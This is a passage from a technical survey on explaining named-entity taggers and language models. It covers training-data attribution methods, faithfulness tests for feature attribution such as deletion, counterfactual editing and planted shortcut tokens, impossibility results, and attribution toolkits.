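Removing annotations therefore means subtracting their conditional loss from the training objective. The four steps above still apply if the conditional loss of the training segment replaces the loss of the whole example. Jain and colleagues also use the conditional loss for the test segment, so the influence of training segment a on test segment b is

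I(a, b) = (1/N) ∇CL(b, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇CL(a, θ̂)

Because the conditional loss holds the other tags fixed, the test segment should cover both words if the tagger got the whole name wrong.

The sum over missing tags also creates a problem for the exact score. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the sum can give the training objective several minima. Retraining without an annotation may then end at a different minimum for reasons that have little to do with the annotation.

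### What remains after the shortcuts

The transformer encoder in Jain and colleagues' main tagger has 123 million parameters, so the full Hessian would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. To simplify the calculation, they leave out the Hessian and compute gradients only for the transition scores and the weights that turn the encoder's vectors into emission scores. They base both choices on an earlier comparison of attribution methods, in which neither much affected the ranking of training examples. They also consider only single training tokens instead of every possible segment.

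Jain and colleagues considered only single tokens to save storage. With an encoder that produces 768 values per token and a scheme of nine tags, one gradient for the emission weights has 6,912 values and takes 27 KB. They estimate that storing a gradient for every segment of every CoNLL training sentence would take about 240 GB, compared with 9 GB for single tokens. Each gradient is the product of two much shorter vectors, and storing those instead can reduce the space by a further factor of nine. One is the encoder's vector f for the word. The other is an error vector e with one entry per tag, which is 1 for the annotated tag and 0 for any other, minus the tagger's probability for that tag given the neighbouring tags.

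This also makes the simplified score easier to understand. Apart from some terms for the transition scores, the influence of one token on another is

(e · e′) × (f · f′)

The second factor measures how similar the two tokens look to the encoder. The first is positive if both annotations push the tagger in the same direction and negative if they push it in opposite directions. Suppose that the test token is "Manchester", that its correct tag is ORG, and that the tagger gives ORG a probability of 0.2 and LOC 0.8. The error vector is then (0.8, −0.8). The table shows three invented training tokens:

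| Annotation | Tagger's probability for it | Similarity f · f′ | Error agreement e · e′ | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOC | 0.70 | 50 | −0.48 | −24 |
| LOC | 0.99 | 60 | −0.016 | −1 |
| ORG | 0.40 | 40 | +0.96 | +38 |

The token in the middle row is the most similar to "Manchester" and has the wrong kind of annotation, but its score is close to zero. The tagger already predicts that annotation with a probability near one, so the error vector is close to zero too. This is a weakness of the score if the probability is high only because the tagger was trained on many tokens with the same mistake.

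The simplified score also treats the encoder as fixed. If training on mislabelled clubs moved the vectors of club names closer to those of cities, the score leaves out this effect, although it may be a large part of how the tagger learned the error.

### How well segment influence works

Jain and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining, but only on a simple linear tagger trained on 1,000 examples. They chose 20 validation tokens that the tagger got wrong and found the 20 training tokens with the strongest estimated influence on each. For each of these 400 training tokens, they removed the annotation, retrained the tagger and measured the change in conditional loss on the validation tokens. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.89. This supports the derivation under favourable conditions, with the Hessian included. It doesn't test the shortcuts they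 used for the transformer tagger, where the assumptions behind influence functions also hold less well.

In another experiment, they planted the cause of an error by inserting an artificial token into some of the CoNLL training sentences, so that the tagger learned to label whatever followed it as a person. They then put the token into validation sentences and searched for the training annotations behind the resulting PER tags. In every case, the training token with the highest segment influence was next to an inserted token. When they computed influence for whole sentences, the top training example contained the inserted token in only 26.3% of cases. But retrieving training tokens with similar encoder vectors also found the planted examples, so the experiment is better evidence for looking at single tokens than for using gradients.

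The results for annotation errors depended on whether the errors followed a pattern. Jain and colleagues added errors to a corrected version of CoNLL. In 20 of the 105 documents about football, they changed the tags of city names within club names from ORG to LOC. In 100 other documents, they gave every name a random label. They then ranked the training documents by how strongly their annotations opposed the correct tags in ten validation documents about football.

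For the random mistakes, this ranking was slightly worse than simple alternatives such as sorting documents by their average loss. This is unsurprising, because a random mistake may not affect the tags in any particular validation document. For the mislabelled clubs, influence substantially outperformed the simple alternatives, but whole-sentence influence did almost as well as segment influence. A football report usually names several clubs, so its wrong tags probably all affect the model in a similar way, and separating them matters less. A developer who wants to clean a dataset in general can therefore start with the loss, which is much easier to compute, and use influence to trace a specific error in the tagger's output.

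Segment influence had a clearer advantage on EBM-NLP, a collection of medical abstracts in which annotators marked the treatments. Jain and colleagues noticed that the crowd workers who annotated the training set only sometimes included the dosage, such as "25 mg", in the treatment. The medical experts who annotated the test set always left it out. For test dosages that the tagger wrongly marked as part of a treatment, the researchers checked whether the top two training examples revealed this inconsistency. The strongest supporting example had to contain a dosage outside the treatment, and the strongest opposing example had to contain one inside it.

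| Method | Examples reveal the conflict | Tokens reveal the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-sentence influence | 35.4% | not applicable |
| Segment influence | 97.9% | 85.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.5% | 83.3% |

The test in the token column is stricter because the highest-ranked token itself must be part of a dosage. On that test, segment influence scores 85.4%, barely ahead of nearest neighbours at 83.3%. All the percentages are consistent with a sample of 48 test dosages, and if that was the sample size, the two methods differ by a single case. The gap of more than 60 percentage points between segment and whole-sentence influence is much harder to attribute to chance.

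The researchers did not test in any of these experiments whether correcting the annotations they had found and retraining the transformer tagger would remove its errors. Segment influence led them to annotations that look like plausible causes. They knew the cause in the planted cases, but for the dosages they have only indirect evidence that the inconsistent annotations produced the errors.

### Similar tokens and copied tags

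A nearest-neighbour explanation lists the training tokens whose encoder vectors are most similar to the test token's, usually by dot product or cosine similarity. It uses only the factor f · f′ of the simplified influence score, so it needs neither gradients nor the correct tag. In the table of invented tokens, it would rank the LOC token with a similarity of 60 first, which would help someone looking for mislabelled clubs. But it would rank that token just as high if its annotation had not affected training.

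Similarity alone also doesn't show which training examples oppose a tag. The examples that most oppose it are often very similar to the test token but annotated differently, whereas the least similar examples are merely irrelevant. Jain and colleagues found no dosages among the least similar tokens. To get the 87.5% in the table above, they had to search separately for the most similar token with the same label as the test token and the most similar one with a different label. A user can only do this after guessing that the annotations conflict. Ranking examples by influence requires no such guess, because the two conflicting examples appear at opposite ends of the same ranking.

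Nearest neighbours are a more faithful explanation if the tagger itself uses them to make its decision. Such a tagger stores the encoder vectors of the annotated training tokens. For a new token, it finds the nearest stored vectors, weights each by its similarity and adds up the weights for each tag. Suppose "Manchester" has three neighbours, two annotated as LOC with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and one annotated as ORG with a weight of 0.2. The tagger gives LOC a probability of 0.8, and the three neighbours fully explain that probability. If the user corrects the annotation of the first neighbour to ORG, the probability of ORG rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the tag changes to ORG without retraining.

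The span classifier by Ouchi and colleagues, described earlier, works the same way with whole names instead of tokens. But the neighbours explain only the last step. The encoder represents the three training tokens as similar to "Manchester" because of what it learned from the entire training set. Correcting an annotation in the store doesn't change the encoder, so a wrong pattern in its vectors can persist. Each token also copies its tag separately, so a developer who adds a CRF has to account for the transition scores again.

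### Tracing generated text

Segment influence is hard to apply to text generation because the conditional loss of one output token depends on the tokens after it as well as those before it. Jain and colleagues point out that computing this loss would require replacing the token with every other token in the vocabulary and recalculating the probability of the rest of the text each time. Methods for language models instead use the ordinary training loss, which is the negative log-probability of each token given the earlier ones. They also score documents or passages, because there are no separate annotations to remove.

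| Method | How it works | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient tracing, such as TracIn | Multiplies the gradients of the output and of each training document, and adds up the products over versions of the model saved during training | A signed score for each document |
| Kronecker-factored influence (K-FAC and EK-FAC) | Applies the influence function with an approximate Hessian | A signed score for each document, which can be split among its tokens |
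| Projection methods, such as TRAK | Compress each gradient into a much shorter vector by random projection, then correct for curvature | A signed score for each document |
| Verbatim matching, such as OLMoTrace | Searches the training data for stretches of the output that occur there word for word | Matching passages and their documents, with no estimate of influence |

K-FAC uses the same structure that made the tagger's gradients easy to store. In any linear layer, one token's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC therefore approximates the layer's part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one for each vector, and inverts them separately. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries with 34 million.

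Verbatim matching shows where a phrase occurs, but the model might have written the same phrase without training on that document. Matching also misses documents that state the same fact in other words. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the model's parameters but avoids the Hessian. It trains one copy of the model towards the generated text and another away from it, and ranks training samples by how much their loss differs between the two. The ranking uses the absolute difference, so it doesn't separate supporting samples from opposing ones.

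### How accurate are the rankings?

Researchers can rarely say which documents taught a large model something, so Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They then measured what share of a fact's documents each attribution method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% and EK-FAC 70%. With 50, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that copied the wording of the test question, TRAK found almost none. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, did well throughout because the invented names were easy to match.

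Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of a training token, even if that token states the fact. The LOC token in the table of invented tokens has the same problem. They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient lacks the factor 1 − p and is therefore 100 times as large at a probability of 0.99. They also averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document, so that irrelevant words no longer outweighed the important ones. In one of the harder settings, the two changes together raised the share of correct documents found by simple gradient products from 1% to 100%.

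They also checked the rankings by retraining on an existing collection of factual sentences. Removing the documents that standard TRAK ranked highest lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 8%, compared with 40% when TRAK used the log-odds. For EK-FAC, the two changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%. This is good evidence that the highest-ranked documents had taught the model those facts. But all the answers were single tokens, and the models learned the facts in fine-tuning, not from the far larger and more varied pretraining data. The log-odds could also be used in segment influence, though Yu and colleagues tested only language models.

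Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining with small GPT-2-style models. For each grammatical pattern or fact, they trained one model on all the data and another without the relevant sentences. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which was evidence that the removed sentences mattered. They then compared each training sentence's influence on the correct test sentence with its influence on an incorrect one, and checked how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern or fact.

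The share reached 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which BM25 found every time. For facts, the share was at most 35%. On the Wikipedia data, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest mentioned only one of a fact's two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both.

Some of these apparent misses may really have influenced the model. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". A model can also get a fact right without having learned the relation, because the correct answer is common in the data. But a user looking for the source of a claim would find most of the sentences about Paris useless. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the rankings vary between training runs.

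*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers filter or reweight the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text embeddings and shared words agreed little with one another on how to rank the training data. A document that ranks high under one kind of method may rank low under another, and the user cannot tell which ranking is more accurate without retraining the model.

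### Steerling: training attribution as part of a model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with built-in explanations. For any passage it generates, it provides scores for the input tokens, scores for concepts that people can understand, and a list of related training passages. A module between the main network and the output layer represents the model's state as a sum of concepts and a remainder, so each output token's logit is exactly the sum of their contributions.

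The training passages come from a separate search. While preparing the data, the developers ran an embedding model over about 11 billion passages and stored a vector for each. To explain a generated passage, the system averages Steerling's internal vectors over the passage, and a small network converts the average into the embedding model's format. The system then returns the training passages with the most similar vectors, along with their sources. Compression reduces each stored vector from 4,096 bytes to 64, but the index still takes about 808 GB.

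This is a nearest-neighbour explanation on a very large scale. Unlike the concept scores, it does not come from the model's own computation, and Madsen and colleagues call it a proxy for influence, not a causal account. They report that when they searched for 1,000 passages already in the index, the top ten results included the passage itself 96.8% of the time. This figure measures how much accuracy the compressed index loses, not whether the passages it returns influenced the output. If Steerling called Manchester United a city, the search would probably return passages about the club or about Manchester, whether or not the model had learned the error from them.

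## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful?

Researchers usually test a feature attribution method indirectly, by removing the words with the highest scores and measuring how the model's output changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two such measures in 2020. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original output when it reads the text x, and let r be the k words with the highest attribution scores. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the definitions as

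comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the explanation is faithful, removing r should lower the probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only r should lower it very little, so sufficiency should be low.

The two-word tagger gave "Manchester" a probability of 0.581 for ORG. Without "United" this was 0.269, and without "Manchester" it was 0.790. With k = 1, the measures compare an explanation that ranks "United" first with one that ranks "Manchester" first:

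| Word ranked first | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| United | 0.581 − 0.269 = 0.312 | 0.581 − 0.790 = −0.209 |
| Manchester | 0.581 − 0.790 = −0.209 | 0.581 − 0.269 = 0.312 |

Both measures rank "United" first. Integrated gradients also ranked it first when we summed the signed values, but ranked "Manchester" first when we used the L2 norm. The norm would therefore fail this test as a ranking of the evidence for ORG.

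The result can depend on k, so DeYoung and colleagues average over several values. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn. Averaging matters when several words carry the same information. In the earlier example, either "United" or "beat" was enough to give ORG a probability of 0.9. Removing only the top word leaves that probability unchanged, so a good explanation scores no better than one that ranks "in" first. Removing the top two words lowers the probability by 0.6 only if those words are "United" and "beat".

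Some models also react more strongly than others to any loss of text. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) therefore uses normalised versions, which compare the result with that of an empty input. For sufficiency, it first computes S(r) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r alone)) and then

normalised sufficiency = [S(r) − S(empty)] / [1 − S(empty)]

A high value is good here. In the two-word example, "United" gets 1 and "Manchester" gets −2.9. The value for "Manchester" is so extreme because the formula divides by the drop in probability when both words are removed, which is only 0.081. Names whose probability hardly changes on an empty input can therefore dominate an average.

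### Why deletion can favour the wrong method

A deletion test has the same weakness as occlusion, since the model may react to an unnatural text as well as to the missing information. Suppose that a tagger relies on "United" and treats most verbs alike, but has never seen a mask token between two names. These invented numbers show what could happen to the probability of ORG at "Manchester":

| Change to the sentence | Probability of ORG | Drop |
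|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| "United" becomes a mask token | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "beat" becomes a mask token | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "United" becomes "Airport" | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| "beat" becomes "met" | 0.89 | 0.01 |

An explanation that ranks "beat" first has the higher comprehensiveness when mask tokens replace the removed words, but "United" is clearly more important than "beat" when ordinary words replace them.

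The test can also be circular. If it removes one word the same way occlusion does, no method can get a higher comprehensiveness than occlusion, whatever causes the model's score to drop.

### Replacing words with other words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, avoid gaps by having a second language model, the editor, rewrite the important words. They train the editor to fill in masked text so that it fits a given label. The test then has four steps:

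1. The model being explained classifies a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured the chosen label over the runner-up.
2. The test masks the top 10% of tokens, and the editor fills the gaps with words that suit the runner-up.
3. The model classifies the new text. If its answer hasn't changed, the test masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.
4. The method's score is the average percentage of tokens masked, and a lower score is better.

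They first checked how natural the altered texts were. They counted a text as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, between 93% and 100% of film-review sentences with mask or unknown tokens were unnatural, compared with at most 11% of those that an editor had rewritten. For a version fine-tuned on the task, at most 2.3% were unnatural, however they replaced the words. Masks may still cause problems in fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can also make a model worse at recognising odd text.

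The table gives some of the results with one of the three editors. Each figure is an average over 200 texts.

| Attribution method | Fine-tuned, film reviews | Instruction-tuned, film reviews | Instruction-tuned, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (L1 norm) | 33.5% | 41.4% | 46.6% |
| Occlusion | 35.5% | 40.8% | 45.0% |
| Input times gradient | 40.5% | 42.9% | 45.8% |
| SHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% | 46.1% |
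| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% | 45.7% |
| Random scores | 44.6% | 44.8% | 44.9% |

The plain gradient and occlusion were clearly better than chance on the fine-tuned model, but no method consistently beat random scores on news topics with the instruction-tuned model. Texts whose label never changed count as 50%, which makes the differences look smaller than they might otherwise be. Integrated gradients may also have done poorly partly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps and an all-zero baseline.

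The choice of replacement also affected how the methods ranked. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors gave largely similar rankings for a given text, whereas deletion, mask tokens and unknown tokens gave rankings that correlated poorly. For the fine-tuned model, all the replacements gave similar rankings.

However, an editor can add new evidence as well as remove old evidence. If it can replace "beat" to get "Manchester" tagged as a location, it could write "is a city near". The tag would change even if "beat" had contributed nothing to the original prediction. The test therefore partly measures how much the editor can change the prediction by rewriting a given position. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the editor may also exploit shortcuts in the model.

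### Soft deletion

Another remedy removes words at random, with probabilities based on their scores. Zhao and Shan's soft versions of the two measures, from 2024, need scores between 0 and 1. For soft sufficiency, the program keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets it to zero. It then measures the distance D between the model's new and original probabilities for the next token, and the distance D₀ when every vector is zero:

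soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

For soft comprehensiveness, it removes each vector with a probability equal to its score and reports D / D₀. Higher values are better for both metrics.

Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method can do well on soft sufficiency just by giving high scores to many words. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores had a higher soft sufficiency than integrated gradients (0.132 versus 0.089) only because they left the model more text to read, an average of 80 words versus 18.

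Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same share π of the words on average. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.64 and 0.16, so it keeps 40% of them on average, while another method keeps 60%. With α = 0.5, the first method's scores become 0.8 and 0.4, so both methods keep 60%, and the order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test with π from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

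Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with three classification and two generation datasets. After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, as they should. But on comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan's own method had the highest average comprehensiveness, and no method clearly led on sufficiency. In general, methods did better than random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed more context or the methods had ranked the top words wrongly. Setting vectors to zero still gives the model an input that no real text produces.

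### Planting the answer

If researchers decide in advance which words a model must use, they don't have to infer the correct explanation from deletions. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, plant a shortcut in the training data of a text classifier. They invent tokens that don't occur in the data, insert them into copies of real texts, and label each copy according to its inserted tokens. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger. The label can depend on a single token, on a token that counts only if another special token is present, or on the order of two tokens.

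Two checks support the assumption that the model uses the shortcut. On new texts with the shortcut, their models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, as expected by chance. Bastings and colleagues then measured what share of the shortcut's tokens each attribution method ranked at the top. These are results on short film reviews:

| Attribution method | BERT, one token | BERT, token plus context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token plus context | LSTM, ordered pair |
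|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The LSTM is a recurrent network, like the encoders of many older taggers. Input times gradient found the single token every time on the LSTM but usually missed it on BERT. The plain gradient was almost perfect on BERT but found only about half of a two-token shortcut on the LSTM. A test on one model, or with one simple shortcut, is therefore weak evidence about other cases.

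Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged a token's gradient values on BERT instead of taking their norm, the share fell to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all their datasets. Integrated gradients found the single token in film reviews 71% of the time with a mask-token baseline and 29% with a zero baseline.

These results come from a single training run per model. The shortcuts are also stronger than most clues in real text, since they always determine the label. A method that gives high scores to any unusual token would do well in the single-token test without being faithful. This is harder in the two-token versions, because Bastings and colleagues also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels.

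### When the source of an answer is known

In question answering, researchers can know where an answer came from without planting anything in the training data. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses passages that contradict what the model has memorised. One passage claims that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it relied on memory. Other versions use an irrelevant passage or two competing passages.

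They tested four attribution methods on four datasets and five models with up to 7 billion parameters. One method, MechLight, is their own. It finds the attention head that contributes most to the chosen answer over its rival and uses that head's attention weights as scores.

One test measured how well the five highest scores in a contradictory passage predict whether the model used the passage or its memory. Occlusion typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty, MechLight 16.5%, and integrated gradients and attention weights about 9%. Another test covered only answers taken from the passage and measured how highly each method ranked the answer word. Integrated gradients did nearly as well as MechLight, with median reciprocal ranks of 0.310 and 0.345, while occlusion scored 0.175. So a method can find the answer word in a passage but still poorly predict whether the model used the passage.

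When Sun and colleagues tested inputs with two long passages, all the methods were biased by position. Occlusion and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, and the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one, even after the researchers swapped the passages. They cannot say how much of this bias comes from the models and how much from the methods.

The comparison may favour MechLight, which picks a head that promotes the passage's answer when the model used the passage and one that promotes the memorised answer when it didn't. Its scores can then reveal the source partly because MechLight chose the head according to that source. The passage may also have influenced a model that reads "Ankara" but answers "Newport" from memory, so high scores for the passage are not necessarily wrong in such cases.

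### Disagreement and reliability

In one film review that Bastings and colleagues show, the plain gradient gives the name "Eastwood" the highest score of all the words, input times gradient and LIME give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier relied on famous people's names could find support for either answer.

Different tests can also rank the same methods differently. Dhaini and colleagues compared eight methods on a film-review classifier with four measures of faithfulness. The plain gradient came first on soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency. The other two measures progressively remove the highest-scoring words and track the model's performance, and the plain gradient came fourth on one and last on the other. The two methods that spread their scores most evenly also had the highest soft comprehensiveness,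 which may be an example of the bias that Huang and Chan later described.

In their study of speech classifiers, Shen and colleagues separate validity, which largely corresponds to faithfulness, from reliability. A reliable method gives similar results when repeated under similar conditions, in this case on several training runs. When they divided the sound into very short stretches, LIME's agreement between runs was barely above that of shuffled scores. For recognising spoken commands, which depends on particular words, agreement rose considerably when they removed whole words from the recording, but not when they merged scores into words afterwards. Removing whole words did not consistently raise agreement for identifying the speaker.

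For text, this suggests that testers should remove whole words rather than merge the scores of word pieces later, although speech differs too much from text to settle the matter. Reliability alone is also weak evidence. A method that always highlights the first word of a sentence is perfectly reliable but uninformative. Low agreement between runs can also be correct, if the runs learned to use different clues. Shen and colleagues assume that their runs work alike because nearly all their answers match, but where at least one run was wrong, the runs agreed only moderately. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a full ranking of strongly correlated features cannot be both faithful and stable, since equally good models can rely on different features.

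### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are linear and have the completeness property described earlier. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

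A model with one input shows the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Behaviour near 1 | Score of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a straight line | 0 | 1 | rises | 1 |
| B: rises to 1.5 halfway, then falls | 0 | 1 | falls | 1 |
| C: falls to 0.5 halfway, then follows A | 5 | 1 | rises | −4 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Models A and B have the same score but react in opposite ways to a small increase. Models A and C behave the same way near the input, but their scores have opposite signs.

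The theorem extends this to many features. It assumes that the baseline can lie outside the range of changes the user asks about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way within that range and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size normally meet these conditions. Suppose a user looks only at the scores and must decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature. If the user's rule recognises every rising model at least 90% of the time, it will also call some falling models rising about 90% of the time, so in the worst case the user does no better than by guessing.

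A worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, though none of text. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing at identifying which way to change a feature or whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

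Bilodeau and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply to linear models, and that the plain gradient, which is not complete, reliably describes very small changes. A CRF's contrast between two tag sequences is linear in the emission scores, so integrated gradients correctly describes the effect of changing those scores, but the problem remains in the encoder. The theorem also concerns only what scores guarantee across all possible models. A method may still find planted tokens in the models that people actually train, as several did in the tests by Bastings and colleagues.

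Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a specific question about a model by running it many times on altered inputs. For example, a user who wants to know whether "Manchester Airport" would get a different tag from "Manchester United" can tag both.

### What changes for a tagger

The experiments above covered classification, question answering and open-ended generation, and several of their choices don't carry over to a tagger. Deleting "Manchester" shifts every later word one place to the left, so a program that compares tags by position would compare the wrong words. The tag of "United" may also change from I-ORG to B-ORG only because the word now begins the name. Replacing a word with one with the same number of pieces avoids the shift. An editor like Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's would also have to leave the name unchanged.

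Each name should have its own ranking and test result. Removing "beat" could lower the probability of ORG for both clubs in the example sentence but leave "London" unchanged, and an average over all six tags would hide this difference. The tester should also record whether neighbouring tags changed. In a CRF, a drop in probability at "Manchester" may come from a new tag on "United", so a test of the whole name should compare two tag sequences.

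Masking the name's own words will usually change the prediction, so almost any method that ranks them first will have high comprehensiveness. Keeping the name and comparing how the methods rank the other words is more informative. A short sentence has few other words, and the top 10% of six words is less than one word, so fixed numbers of words work better than percentages. Methods that score phrases also need an adjustment, because removing a phrase removes more text than removing a word. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) therefore adjusts the number of top items until each type of explanation removes the same number of tokens.

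Agreement with the words that people have highlighted measures how plausible an explanation is, so it can't replace these tests. In the comparison by Dhaini and colleagues, SHAP agreed best with human highlights but came last on one of the two measures that remove words step by step and second to last on the other.

### A planted test for named entity recognition

Few studies seem to test feature attribution on taggers where the tokens that determine the predictions are known. Jain and colleagues planted tokens in NER data, but they were testing methods that search for training examples. The design by Bastings and colleagues could be adapted to tagging, with "zorp" as a cue for organisations, "wug" for locations and "fep" as a meaningless decoy.

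1. **Prepare the tokens.** Add all three to the tagger's vocabulary so that the tokeniser doesn't split them.
2. **Plant the cue.** Copy enough training sentences to enlarge the data by about 20%. In each copy, replace one name with an invented two-word name, such as "Velmora Tandis", and insert "zorp" or "wug" between one and five words before it. Tag the name B-ORG, I-ORG after "zorp" and B-LOC, I-LOC after "wug". Choose the cue at random and use every invented name equally often with both, so that neither the name nor the rest of the sentence predicts the type. Insert "fep" in the same range in half of the copies.
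3. **Train two taggers.** Train one on the enlarged data and one on the original data, with the same architecture. They should have about the same F1 on the original test set.
4. **Check that the tagger uses the cue.** Build test sentences with new invented names. The tagger that saw the cues should get nearly every type right, and the other should do no better than chance between ORG and LOC. Then swap "zorp" and "wug" in each sentence and keep only the names whose type changes. The swap moves no words, and it shows for each name that the cue decides the type.
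5. **Explain each name.** Attribute the score difference between the ORG and LOC sequences for that name, with the other tags fixed. Rank the words outside the name, and record how often the cue comes first, whether its sign is right and where "fep" ranks.
6. **Add a second name.** Put two invented names in some training and test sentences, each with its own cue before it. Swap one cue at a time to measure its effect on both names, and check whether the scores for each name match those effects.

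The results need to be compared with random scores and with a trivial rule, such as always choosing the word just before the name, which finds the cue 20% of the time if all five distances are equally common. With 200 names, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a method at 88% would not be clearly worse. Training the model several times would show whether the differences between methods persist.

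Repeating step 5 with only the emission scores as the target would separate errors caused by the method from errors caused by the choice of target. If a method finds the cue when explaining the sequence contrast but not when explaining the emission score of one word, the error comes from the target. The same data can also test explanations of boundaries if "zorp" means that both invented words form the name and "wug" means that the name ends after the first.

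A good result would hold only for that architecture and that kind of cue. "United" is a weaker clue than "zorp" because it also occurs in names of countries and airlines, and it often appears beside other evidence for a football club. A test in which two tokens have to occur together would be closer to the case of "United". Bastings and colleagues' results on the LSTM suggest that some methods would pass the simple test but fail this harder one.

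## Which toolkits implement these methods, and what do they leave out?

Open-source Python libraries contain most of the attribution methods described so far, so developers rarely have to program them. Finding a library that supports their model is often harder. Many developers load their models with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which has separate classes for text classifiers, taggers and generators. A toolkit written for one of these classes may not work with another.

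### What each toolkit accepts

Text classifiers have the most support. Two toolkits, ferret and EvalxNLP, are for classification. In ferret, a single call runs five attribution methods on a sentence (*Explaining*), which makes disagreements between them easy to spot. EvalxNLP, by Dhaini and colleagues, has eight methods and can use a language model to put the scores into words.

Inseq covers text generation models, including translation models. *Interpreto* works with classifiers and models that continue a prompt, but its attribution methods don't support translation models with a separate encoder. The comparison of libraries in *Interpreto* lists SHAP, which computes Shapley values, as supporting both classification and generation.

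Transformers Interpret (*Explainability for Transformers models in 2 lines*) is unusual in offering a ready-made explainer for taggers, though its developer labels it experimental. ELI5's *Tutorials* include one on NER with a linear CRF. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* describes a more general library that works on any PyTorch model and explains whichever output the user selects. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool that lets users decide how to divide the text.

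| Toolkit | Attribution methods | Models | Built-in tests | Release or paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 22 | Any PyTorch model | Infidelity, sensitivity | 0.9.0 |
| SHAP | Shapley values | Classifiers, generators | None | 2017 paper |
| Inseq | 12 | Generators | None | 0.6.0 (2024) |
| Interpreto | 10 | Classifiers, prompt-based generators | Insertion, deletion | 2025 paper |
| ferret | 5 | Classifiers | Six measures | 2023 paper |
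| EvalxNLP | 8 | Classifiers | Nine measures | 2025 paper |
| Transformers Interpret | Uses Captum | Classifiers, taggers | None listed | 0.10.0 |
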